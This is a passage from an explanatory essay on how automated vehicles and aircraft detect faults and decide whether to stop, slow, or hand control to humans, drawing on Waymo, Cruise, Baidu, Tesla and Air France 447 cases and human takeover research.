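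Designers have to choose some of these responses before they build the vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* distinguishes three policies for a vehicle after a fault: carry on as normal, carry on with reduced abilities, or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The policy determines which parts must keep working after the fault. Suppose the van loses the sensors on one side. It can still brake in its lane with its front sensors, but it has to detect vehicles beside and behind it to cross a lane of traffic to the hard shoulder. The paper's method therefore checks whether a vehicle can still sense in each direction that matters.

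### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull out of the dive. Software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

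*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A monitor watches the main controller, which may be a person or software. If the controller's commands would make the machine unsafe, a backup changes them or takes over.

A common version is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between two controllers. The complex controller performs well, but engineers can't prove that it is safe, perhaps because it learned from data. The safety controller does much less, but is simple enough that engineers can prove what it will do. In the van, the complex controller might be a learned planner that steers through traffic, and the safety controller might only brake in a straight line. Engineers can then update the planner without repeating the safety proof.

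The machine has to switch to its safety controller while that controller can still keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines recoverable states as those from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. By this definition, a van travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road is in a recoverable state as long as any stalled car ahead is at least 60 metres away.

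The decision module needs a margin on top of that, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the planner could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. By the next check the van would be 2 metres closer to the stalled car and travelling at 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 61.1 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch if the car is less than about 63.1 metres away. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes a similar check, which predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, in which engineers multiply the fastest possible change in the machine's state by the length of an interval and shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the result.

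The safety controller takes over too late if the margin is too small, and the van brakes for no reason if it is too large. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce needless switching in a wheeled robot that follows a path. They calculate in advance the regions from which the robot can recover under different conditions. The robot then combines the regions that apply at the moment, so it doesn't always have to allow for the worst case. It can also choose between several safety controllers. In their tests, which included a physical robot, the design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time between control commands, so computing time was not an obstacle, on this robot at least.

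Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which switch back as soon as the machine is in a safe state. An unlatched van could switch back and forth between controllers at the edge of a fog bank, like the van with a single visibility threshold.

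Aviation has a standard for this approach, F3269, which the standards body ASTM published in October 2017. NASA says its own work on small drones led to the standard. The current edition, ASTM (2021), describes a safety monitor that disengages a complex function when that function isn't working correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, and then starts a recovery function. Its worked examples include ground-collision avoidance, and an appendix covers timing and delay. NASA's work also covered when to put safety ahead of the mission, and when to put protecting people ahead of protecting the aircraft. For example, a drone with a failing battery might have to ditch in an empty field instead of crossing a busy road to get home.

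Run-time assurance has two weaknesses in unforeseen conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the safety controller and decision module have to work every time. Their model of the world also has to be accurate. On ice, the van needs 110 metres to stop, so switching to the safety controller at 63 metres is far too late. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real machine behaves very differently from the model. They discuss models that allow for a range of behaviour, but someone has to choose a range wide enough to include ice.

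The safety controller also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car or a helicopter-type drone can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so engineers may have it fly in a safe circle, but this is only temporary because it will eventually run out of fuel. A spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

### When is it worth stopping?

Even if the van can stop, it may do more harm by stopping than by carrying on. One way to decide is to compare the expected costs. Let p be the probability that continuing causes harm, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of stopping. The expected cost of continuing is pH, so the van should stop when

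p > C/H

Suppose a crash would cost £1,000,000, and stopping a van in a lay-by would cost £2,000 in delays and recovery. The van should stop if the chance of a crash from continuing is above 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. Now suppose the van would have to stop in a live motorway lane, with a 4.8% chance that another vehicle hits it. If that crash would also cost £1,000,000, the risk adds £48,000 to the cost of stopping, which brings the total to £50,000 and the threshold to 5%. If the chance of a crash from continuing is 1%, the van should therefore stop when there is a lay-by beside it, but in the motorway lane it should keep going until it reaches a safer place.

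The formula compares only continuing and stopping, and a third choice may be better than both. With a 1% chance of harm, continuing at 20 m/s has an expected cost of £10,000. Suppose slowing to 10 m/s reduces the chance of harm to 0.1% and costs £100 in delay. The expected cost is then £1,100, which is less than the £2,000 for stopping, so the van should slow down.

The van also needs a value for p, which a monitor's alarm doesn't give directly. In the previous section's example, the monitor's alarms were right only 0.94% of the time. If one unsafe moment in ten leads to a crash, a single alarm means a 0.094% chance of harm. That is below even the lower threshold, so the van should probably slow down and look for more evidence. For a condition that nobody listed, any value of p is a guess, but a rough guess is sometimes enough. For example, a van whose lidar finds no road ahead clearly faces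 more than a 0.2% chance of harm.

The formula leaves out who bears each risk. The company and its customers bear most of the £2,000 if the van stops, while a cyclist may bear most of the £1,000,000 if it carries on. The formula gives a pound of lost revenue the same weight as a pound of someone else's injury. There is a good case for giving the company's own losses less weight, because it imposes the risk on the cyclist. Stopping in a live lane also moves danger from people ahead of the van to its passengers and the drivers behind.

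It also treats the danger of stopping as fixed, although that danger can grow with time. A car that stops in a dip during a storm may be safe for ten minutes and under water after twenty. A drone that hovers while it waits for the wind to drop uses up the battery it needs to land. Designers therefore have to consider whether the machine will still be safe in half an hour, as well as whether it can stop now.

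### Waymo's cars and floodwater

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has faced this problem repeatedly in 2026. On 20 April, one of its cars, unoccupied, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to Waymo's recall report, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek.

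The car's sensors and software recognised a dangerous condition before the car entered it, which earlier sections described as difficult. But the car slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo also describes the defect as a failure to stop, saying that on higher-speed roads a car may only slow down when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. A better flood sensor would not have fixed this. The report gives no cause. The designers may have been trying to avoid sudden stops on fast roads, which are also dangerous, but this is a guess.

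Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate (their ODD), using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This makes a car less likely to meet a flood, but doesn't by itself change what the car does when it meets one.

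In early May, another Waymo car stopped at water on a street in Austin instead of driving through it, and blocked traffic. Human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

The interim remedy did not keep the cars out of floodwater. On 20 May, a month after every affected car had received it, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. AccuWeather describes videos of a Waymo car stalled with water nearly up to its headlights, and a journalist's ride in a car that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded. The cars may have failed to detect the water, misjudged its depth, or detected it and carried on as in San Antonio, and no one can tell which without the cars' logs.

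Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin after flooding. By 25 May 2026, it had also paused driving on fast highways to improve how its cars handled roadworks (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*).

Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on central San Francisco on 18 November, nearly the average for the whole month. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend the service until shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger said remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts.

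Some of these cars seem to have stopped because of the water instead of driving into it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking junctions, apparently because they could not or would not go through. One waited in the middle of the road and told its passenger to stay inside. If the cars did detect the water, they still responded poorly, because they stopped where they obstructed traffic and where the water could rise around them.

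Waymo does not seem to have announced a final remedy for the flood recall by late November. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) told the company to file an amended report describing one. Half a year later, news coverage still mentioned only the weather restrictions and Waymo's work on further software safeguards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does describe a software remedy for a separate recall over roadworks on freeways. The new software recognises freeway roadworks better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be driving through them. Like the flood recall, this one involved both detection and response. It did not settle the problem, as California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November.

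### Machines that stopped in the wrong place

Several accidents and traffic jams show that it isn't enough for a car to stop whenever it is in doubt. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that they are generally programmed to do this, and what happened in San Antonio may seem to support that approach.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

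Pulling over is usually safer than waiting in a live lane, so the Cruise car was following a reasonable rule. The result was disastrous because the software had the wrong information about the crash and had not detected that somebody was underneath the car. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a crash like this. In San Antonio, by contrast, the car detected the danger but responded badly.

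When a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, too many Waymo cars needed help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests built up into a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, so that other drivers had to go round them.

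Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. A single car that waits a minute at a dark junction does little harm, but many cars waiting at once can block streets for other traffic, including fire engines. The cost of stopping in the formula above therefore depends on how many other vehicles stop for the same reason. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more readily.

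In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that such a stop shouldn't count as reaching a minimal risk condition. He has been pressing for four years for *J3016*, the SAE vocabulary, to set a minimum standard for the term. He thinks that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a jam like that requires moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

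On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped on the roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Their doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that people were stuck in the cars for nearly two hours.

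A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's remote servers. This triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped the cars where they were, and several drivers then rear-ended them. The explanation is not an official finding, but if it is right, nothing was wrong with the road or the weather, and the fallback itself created most of the danger. Each car could presumably still have used its own sensors to reach the side of the road. The commentary also reports that a draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

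The stoppage also affected other companies. China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### Over-caution and the decision to keep a fleet at home

A company may be able to avoid blame by making its cars stop too often, while the harm falls on other people. If its car drives into a creek, everybody knows which car did it, but if a stopped car delays an ambulance by three minutes, it may be impossible to show that the patient would otherwise have recovered. Smith says that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising automated vehicles. A stopped car also earns nothing, which gives the company a reason to keep it moving, but neither incentive reliably leads to the right amount of caution.

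A few successful crossings by human drivers are weak evidence that the car in Austin was over-cautious when it stopped at the water, since shallow-looking water can hide a broken road or a strong current. Suppose stopping costs £2,000 and one such crossing in 1,000 ends in harm costing £1,000,000. The expected cost of crossing is then £1,000, so the car should cross if the aim is to minimise expected cost.

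A human driver who makes that choice takes a small risk once, mostly with her own life, but a robotaxi company makes it for the whole fleet when it writes the software. If its cars cross such water 5,000 times, it should expect about five accidents, with passengers who had no say in the decision. The formula still favours crossing, because 5,000 stops would cost £10 million and five accidents £5 million. But the company knows in advance that its policy will probably hurt people, and it should at least be able to justify it to them. It should also look for a cheaper way to avoid the water than stopping, such as sending cars by another route.

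Waymo can avoid many of these choices by keeping its cars off the road before a storm arrives. It paused its San Francisco service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. It paused service again from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, five days after its cars got stuck, this time before the storms arrived. According to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited severe storm forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advice. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," Waymo wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

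People decide on such a pause using forecasts for the whole city, so it doesn't depend on a car recognising floodwater or finding somewhere to stop. The cars are safely in the depot when the water rises, but only if the pause comes early enough. On 18 November, Waymo had the forecast and reduced its fleet, but the remaining cars were still on the streets when the water arrived.

The company still needs to decide how likely a flood must be before it pauses its service. Suppose a day's pause costs it £200,000, and a flood with the fleet on the road would cost it £300,000 in damaged and stranded cars. If it counts only its own losses, it should pause when the chance of a flood exceeds 67% (200,000/300,000). If blocked streets would cost everyone else another £700,000 and the company counts that too, the threshold falls to 20% (200,000/1,000,000). A company that ignores other people's losses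 will therefore keep its cars on the road at flood risks between 20% and 67%, when it should pause.

Pausing service can also put other people at risk, since a passenger who can't get a robotaxi may drive through the storm herself or be unable to leave a flooded district. That matters little while most people have other ways to travel, but Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley want emergency plans to allow for a time when many people depend on automated vehicles. Forecasts also don't help with a sudden power cut or lost connection, so the cars will still need a safe way to stop when nobody has had time to call them back.

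## How much of the duty can be handed to a human operator?

A maker can leave part of the response to a person in the vehicle or in a control room. This often makes sense because people can work out odd situations that are new to the software. But people need time to take over, and the vehicle keeps moving while they do.

A hypothetical version of the delivery van has a driver on board. She may read while the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but she has to respond to a takeover request. At 20 m/s, the van enters a bank of fog that cuts visibility to 40 metres. The times in the table are illustrative, except the last, which is calculated from braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road.

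| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The fog begins and the monitor recognises it | 2 s | 40 m |
| The van sounds the alert | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| The driver looks up and understands | 4 s | 80 m |
| The driver moves her foot and presses the brake | 1 s | 20 m |
| The van brakes to a stop | 5 s | 50 m |
| Total | 12.5 s | 200 m |

If the van had braked by itself half a second after recognising the fog, it would have stopped after 100 metres instead of 200. Each extra second the driver needs to understand the situation adds 20 metres, half the distance she can see.

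The van can also start slowing while it waits for her to respond. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² once the alert has sounded, it is down to 10 m/s when she presses the brake five seconds later, and it stops about 138 metres into the fog. If she never responds, it has at least halved its speed by then. However, a driver behind may not expect a van to slow down in fog for no visible reason.

### How long people take to resume control

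The four seconds in the table could easily be two or twenty. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration instead of a light alone. They took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing something else that they had to look at.

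Zhang and colleagues also found that whatever makes drivers slower on average also makes their response times vary more, so a maker can't add the same safety margin to every average. If the average is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1 second, a margin of two standard deviations brings the allowance to 5 seconds. If the average is 6 seconds and the standard deviation is 3 seconds, the same rule gives 12 seconds.

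*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined handovers without an emergency. Twenty-six people rode in a simulated automated car at 70 mph, sometimes watching the road and sometimes reading, and were occasionally asked to take control. The median time to do so was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest responses took nearly 26 seconds and 21 seconds, respectively.

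At the van's speed, the median reader would cover about 120 metres before taking over and the slowest 420. If a maker allowed six seconds, more than twice the 2.7-second average, about half of these readers would not take over in time. The meta-analysis suggests that they would have been faster if they had seen a danger. But in a simulator study, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds decided faster but on the whole handled the manoeuvre worse.

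Most studies measure only the time until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, and a driver can do any of these before she understands the situation. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, kept measuring after the handover and found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their control of the car. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 700 to 800 metres in that time.

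Bad weather causes many handovers and also makes them harder. Shuo Li, Phil Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested 76 younger and older drivers in a simulator in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Drivers in both age groups took longer to take over in bad weather, especially snow and fog, and drove worse afterwards. One would expect this, since a driver who looks up into fog sees less and needs longer to make sense of it. A takeover time measured on a clear simulated motorway is therefore a poor guide to how much warning the van must give about fog.

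The real figures may well be worse than any of these. Volunteers in a simulator are awake, know that someone is watching them, and expect something to happen within the hour. A driver who hasn't had to take over in six months is unlikely to be expecting it.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about chemical plants and other automated processes. She observed that designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

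Both tasks are harder than they look. Research on vigilance has shown that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen.

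Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. The driver in the fog has four seconds to find out, whereas operators in manually run plants, Bainbridge noted, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

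An automatic system can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a crosswind slowly builds and the van steers against it a little more each minute. The driver notices nothing, because the van stays in the middle of its lane. When the van reaches the limit of what it can correct, the driver has to take over a vehicle that is already close to leaving the road. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should therefore fail in an obvious way. This conflicts with engineers' common aim of making performance decline gradually, but a designer can have both if the van shows the driver how much it is correcting.

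Bainbridge pointed out that a company can train operators for failures it has thought of, in a simulator or by having them work by hand for part of each shift, but can't simulate a failure nobody has imagined. Written procedures don't cover such failures either. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when no instruction applies. She also concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A company is unlikely to welcome this, since it probably bought the system to spend less on people.

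### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded in its final report of July 2012 that ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers detected that the speed readings no longer agreed and disconnected the autopilot, then the automatic control of engine power. They also switched the flight controls to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

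The detection worked. The aircraft detected within moments that it had lost information it needed, and it handed control to two trained pilots while the captain was resting. They could have kept the aircraft level by holding roughly its usual pitch and engine power until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

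The fault that caused the handover was brief. According to the BEA, the captain's speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and no display was wrong for much more than a minute. By the time all the readings were correct again, the aircraft was in a stall that the crew never recognised.

Several of the BEA's findings concern the information and training the crew had when they took over the controls. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the cockpit did not display this clearly, so the crew had to work out the cause from its effects. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Later it stopped, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the readings behind the warning as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude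 with unreliable speed readings, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Crews on other Airbus flights had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so one disaster doesn't show that a handover to pilots is hopeless. But the designers' plan depended on every crew coping, including a surprised one at night in a storm. An automatic mode that held the existing pitch and power for a minute might have given the crew time to think. It would have been hard to show that this mode was safe without a reliable airspeed, but the designers were asking the crew to manage the same task with no preparation.

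### Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the subject of the most detailed public inquiry into whether a vehicle can recognise its own limits and warn a person in time. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

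In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA first described the possible defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility, but by March 2026 it was describing it as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

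On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

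Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version as well as the original. In March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it planned to study six more recent incidents. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps that Tesla described in its data and labelling.

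Tesla also claimed in April 2025 to have solved part of the problem, saying that a technique called direct photon-counting eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The regulator notes this claim in the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Investigators have since asked for the tests behind the claim.

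They asked in a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. For each poor-visibility condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla has to state how long it takes:

- from when something obscuring the view first appears until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to carry on or disengage
- from first detection until it alerts the driver
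- from the alert until it disengages

These are close to the steps in the table for the van, up to the point where the human gets involved. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering before the system disengages, and list the conditions the system can't recognise at all. For each crash, the regulator wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, the car's speed, and whether the alerts were visual, audible or not shown to the driver. It counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, so Tesla can't exclude a crash because the system handed over at the last moment.

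NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what Tesla did to study the effect on drivers. The change seems to make the alert worse, given how much sound speeds up a takeover. It might be defensible if the old alert went off so often that drivers had learned to ignore it. NHTSA evidently knows about that trade-off, because it asks how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this led the system to miss more real cases. It also requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, which would be far more informative than anything now public about this monitor.

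On the driver's part in the handover, Tesla must give the regulator its data on how quickly drivers react, including how it recruited the people it tested. It must also say where drivers may put their hands and what else they may do while FSD is on. The regulator also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

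Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of its owner's manual, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and that the car may drive at a speed unsuited to fog or ice. Tesla requires drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times, and says they are "always responsible for safe vehicle operation". It adds that a lack of alerts from the system that monitors their attention doesn't mean they can stop paying attention.

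A fair argument for this position is that a driver using driver assistance should already be watching the road, so nothing is handed over to her. She can see a fog bank through the windscreen at least as soon as the cameras can detect it, and she can slow down without waiting for an alert.

The driver can see the road but can't tell what the cameras are detecting. Low sun might blind a camera while she, with the visor down, clearly sees the car in front. She assumes that FSD has detected it too, so she has no reason to brake early. Only the car can detect that its own view has failed, so a general instruction to pay attention doesn't replace a warning from the car. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

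Instructions don't reliably produce the supervision that Tesla asks for, either. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable driver assistance system on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some of the drivers, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drove into the obstacle while looking at it. They had seen it but expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would have rated these people as attentive.

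Some drivers don't watch the road at all. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part. If the driver was right, two safeguards failed at once. The software didn't stop for the closure, and the driver monitoring didn't wake him or stop the car.

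A month later, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather, better avoidance of deep standing water, and less strict driver monitoring in the profiles for faster driving. If the driving improvements are real, drivers will need to intervene less often, and they will probably be less ready when they do.

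Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still open in October, and NHTSA has not announced that it found the system defective. The crashes also don't show how often the monitor fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it warned a driver early enough and no crash followed.

### Remote operators

A driverless van has nobody on board to warn, so its maker may rely on a remote operator. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) distinguishes several arrangements. In remote monitoring, a person observes the vehicle but can't take over the driving. In remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving and a person advises it, for example by marking a path round an obstacle. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance.

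Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox use remote assistance. Hans and Walter think this is mainly because it is simpler to build and fits easily into the existing software. They argue that companies should choose between remote assistance and remote driving according to the situations in which the automated driving system needs help. At roadworks, for instance, a van with remote assistance has to stop because the assistant can only resolve a static situation. The stop may hold up traffic. A remote driver can take over while the van is moving and drive it for any distance without lane markings. At a toll station, where the van has already stopped and only needs someone to interpret a gesture from the staff, remote assistance is enough.

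Their comparison is a reasoned argument, not an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. Still, they acknowledge that remote driving's main weakness is its dependence on the network. It works only where the connection is good, so the area it covers can be split into disconnected patches. Remote assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay than remote driving.

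A lost connection is most dangerous when the remote driver is making up for something the ADS can't do. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator to take it through. Halfway along, the connection fails. The operator can no longer steer, and the ADS is in a place where its designers never ensured it could stop safely. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and simply brakes in a straight line, with another car following. They judged this unsafe under their assumptions.

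They consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. They would therefore permit remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built for that purpose, so that a lost connection leads to a controlled stop. The remote operator can still guide the van through roadworks that confuse its route planning, but not into any place where it couldn't stop safely alone. The maker can therefore leave route-finding to the operator, but must still ensure that the van can stop safely by itself.

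Weather can defeat the remote operator along with the machine. He sees the road through the van's own cameras, so fog that hides a stalled car from the software usually hides it from him too. He also sees it late. Suppose he needs one second to react, and the video and his commands together take another 0.3 seconds to travel. With 40 metres of visibility on a wet road, the formula for the highest safe speed gives

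4 × (√(1.3² + 2 × 40/4) − 1.3) = 13.4 m/s

while the ADS, with its half-second reaction time, could stop in time from 16 m/s. If water on the lens and video compression cut his view to 30 metres, his limit falls to about 11 m/s. A remote human may understand a strange scene better than the software does, but in plain fog he has to drive more slowly than the machine he is helping.

### How many machines can one person look after?

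Companies want each remote operator to look after many vehicles, since otherwise they might as well put a driver in each one. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4% of the time, and the company had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure for this in 2003, called fan-out. If a robot can work alone for a time N before it needs a person, and the person then spends a time I on it, one person can look after at most

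N/I + 1

robots. A car that drives for 32 minutes between requests and needs one minute of help each time, or about 3% of its time, gives a fan-out of 33. With 20 cars, the operator seems to have plenty of slack.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that no two cars need help at the same time. If 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, independently of one another, then at least two need it at once about 12% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ − 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹). At least one then has to wait, which is acceptable for a car stopped at a kerb but not for one still moving into fog.

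In a storm, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Suppose each car drives for only four minutes between requests. The fan-out drops to 5, but the operator still has 20 cars. He can handle one request a minute, and since a moving car makes a request every four minutes, he can keep only about four cars moving. The other 16 are stopped in the road, waiting for him. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut had a similar cause, and a company that staffs for the average day will have the same problem. The storm may also slow the network, which makes each request take longer.

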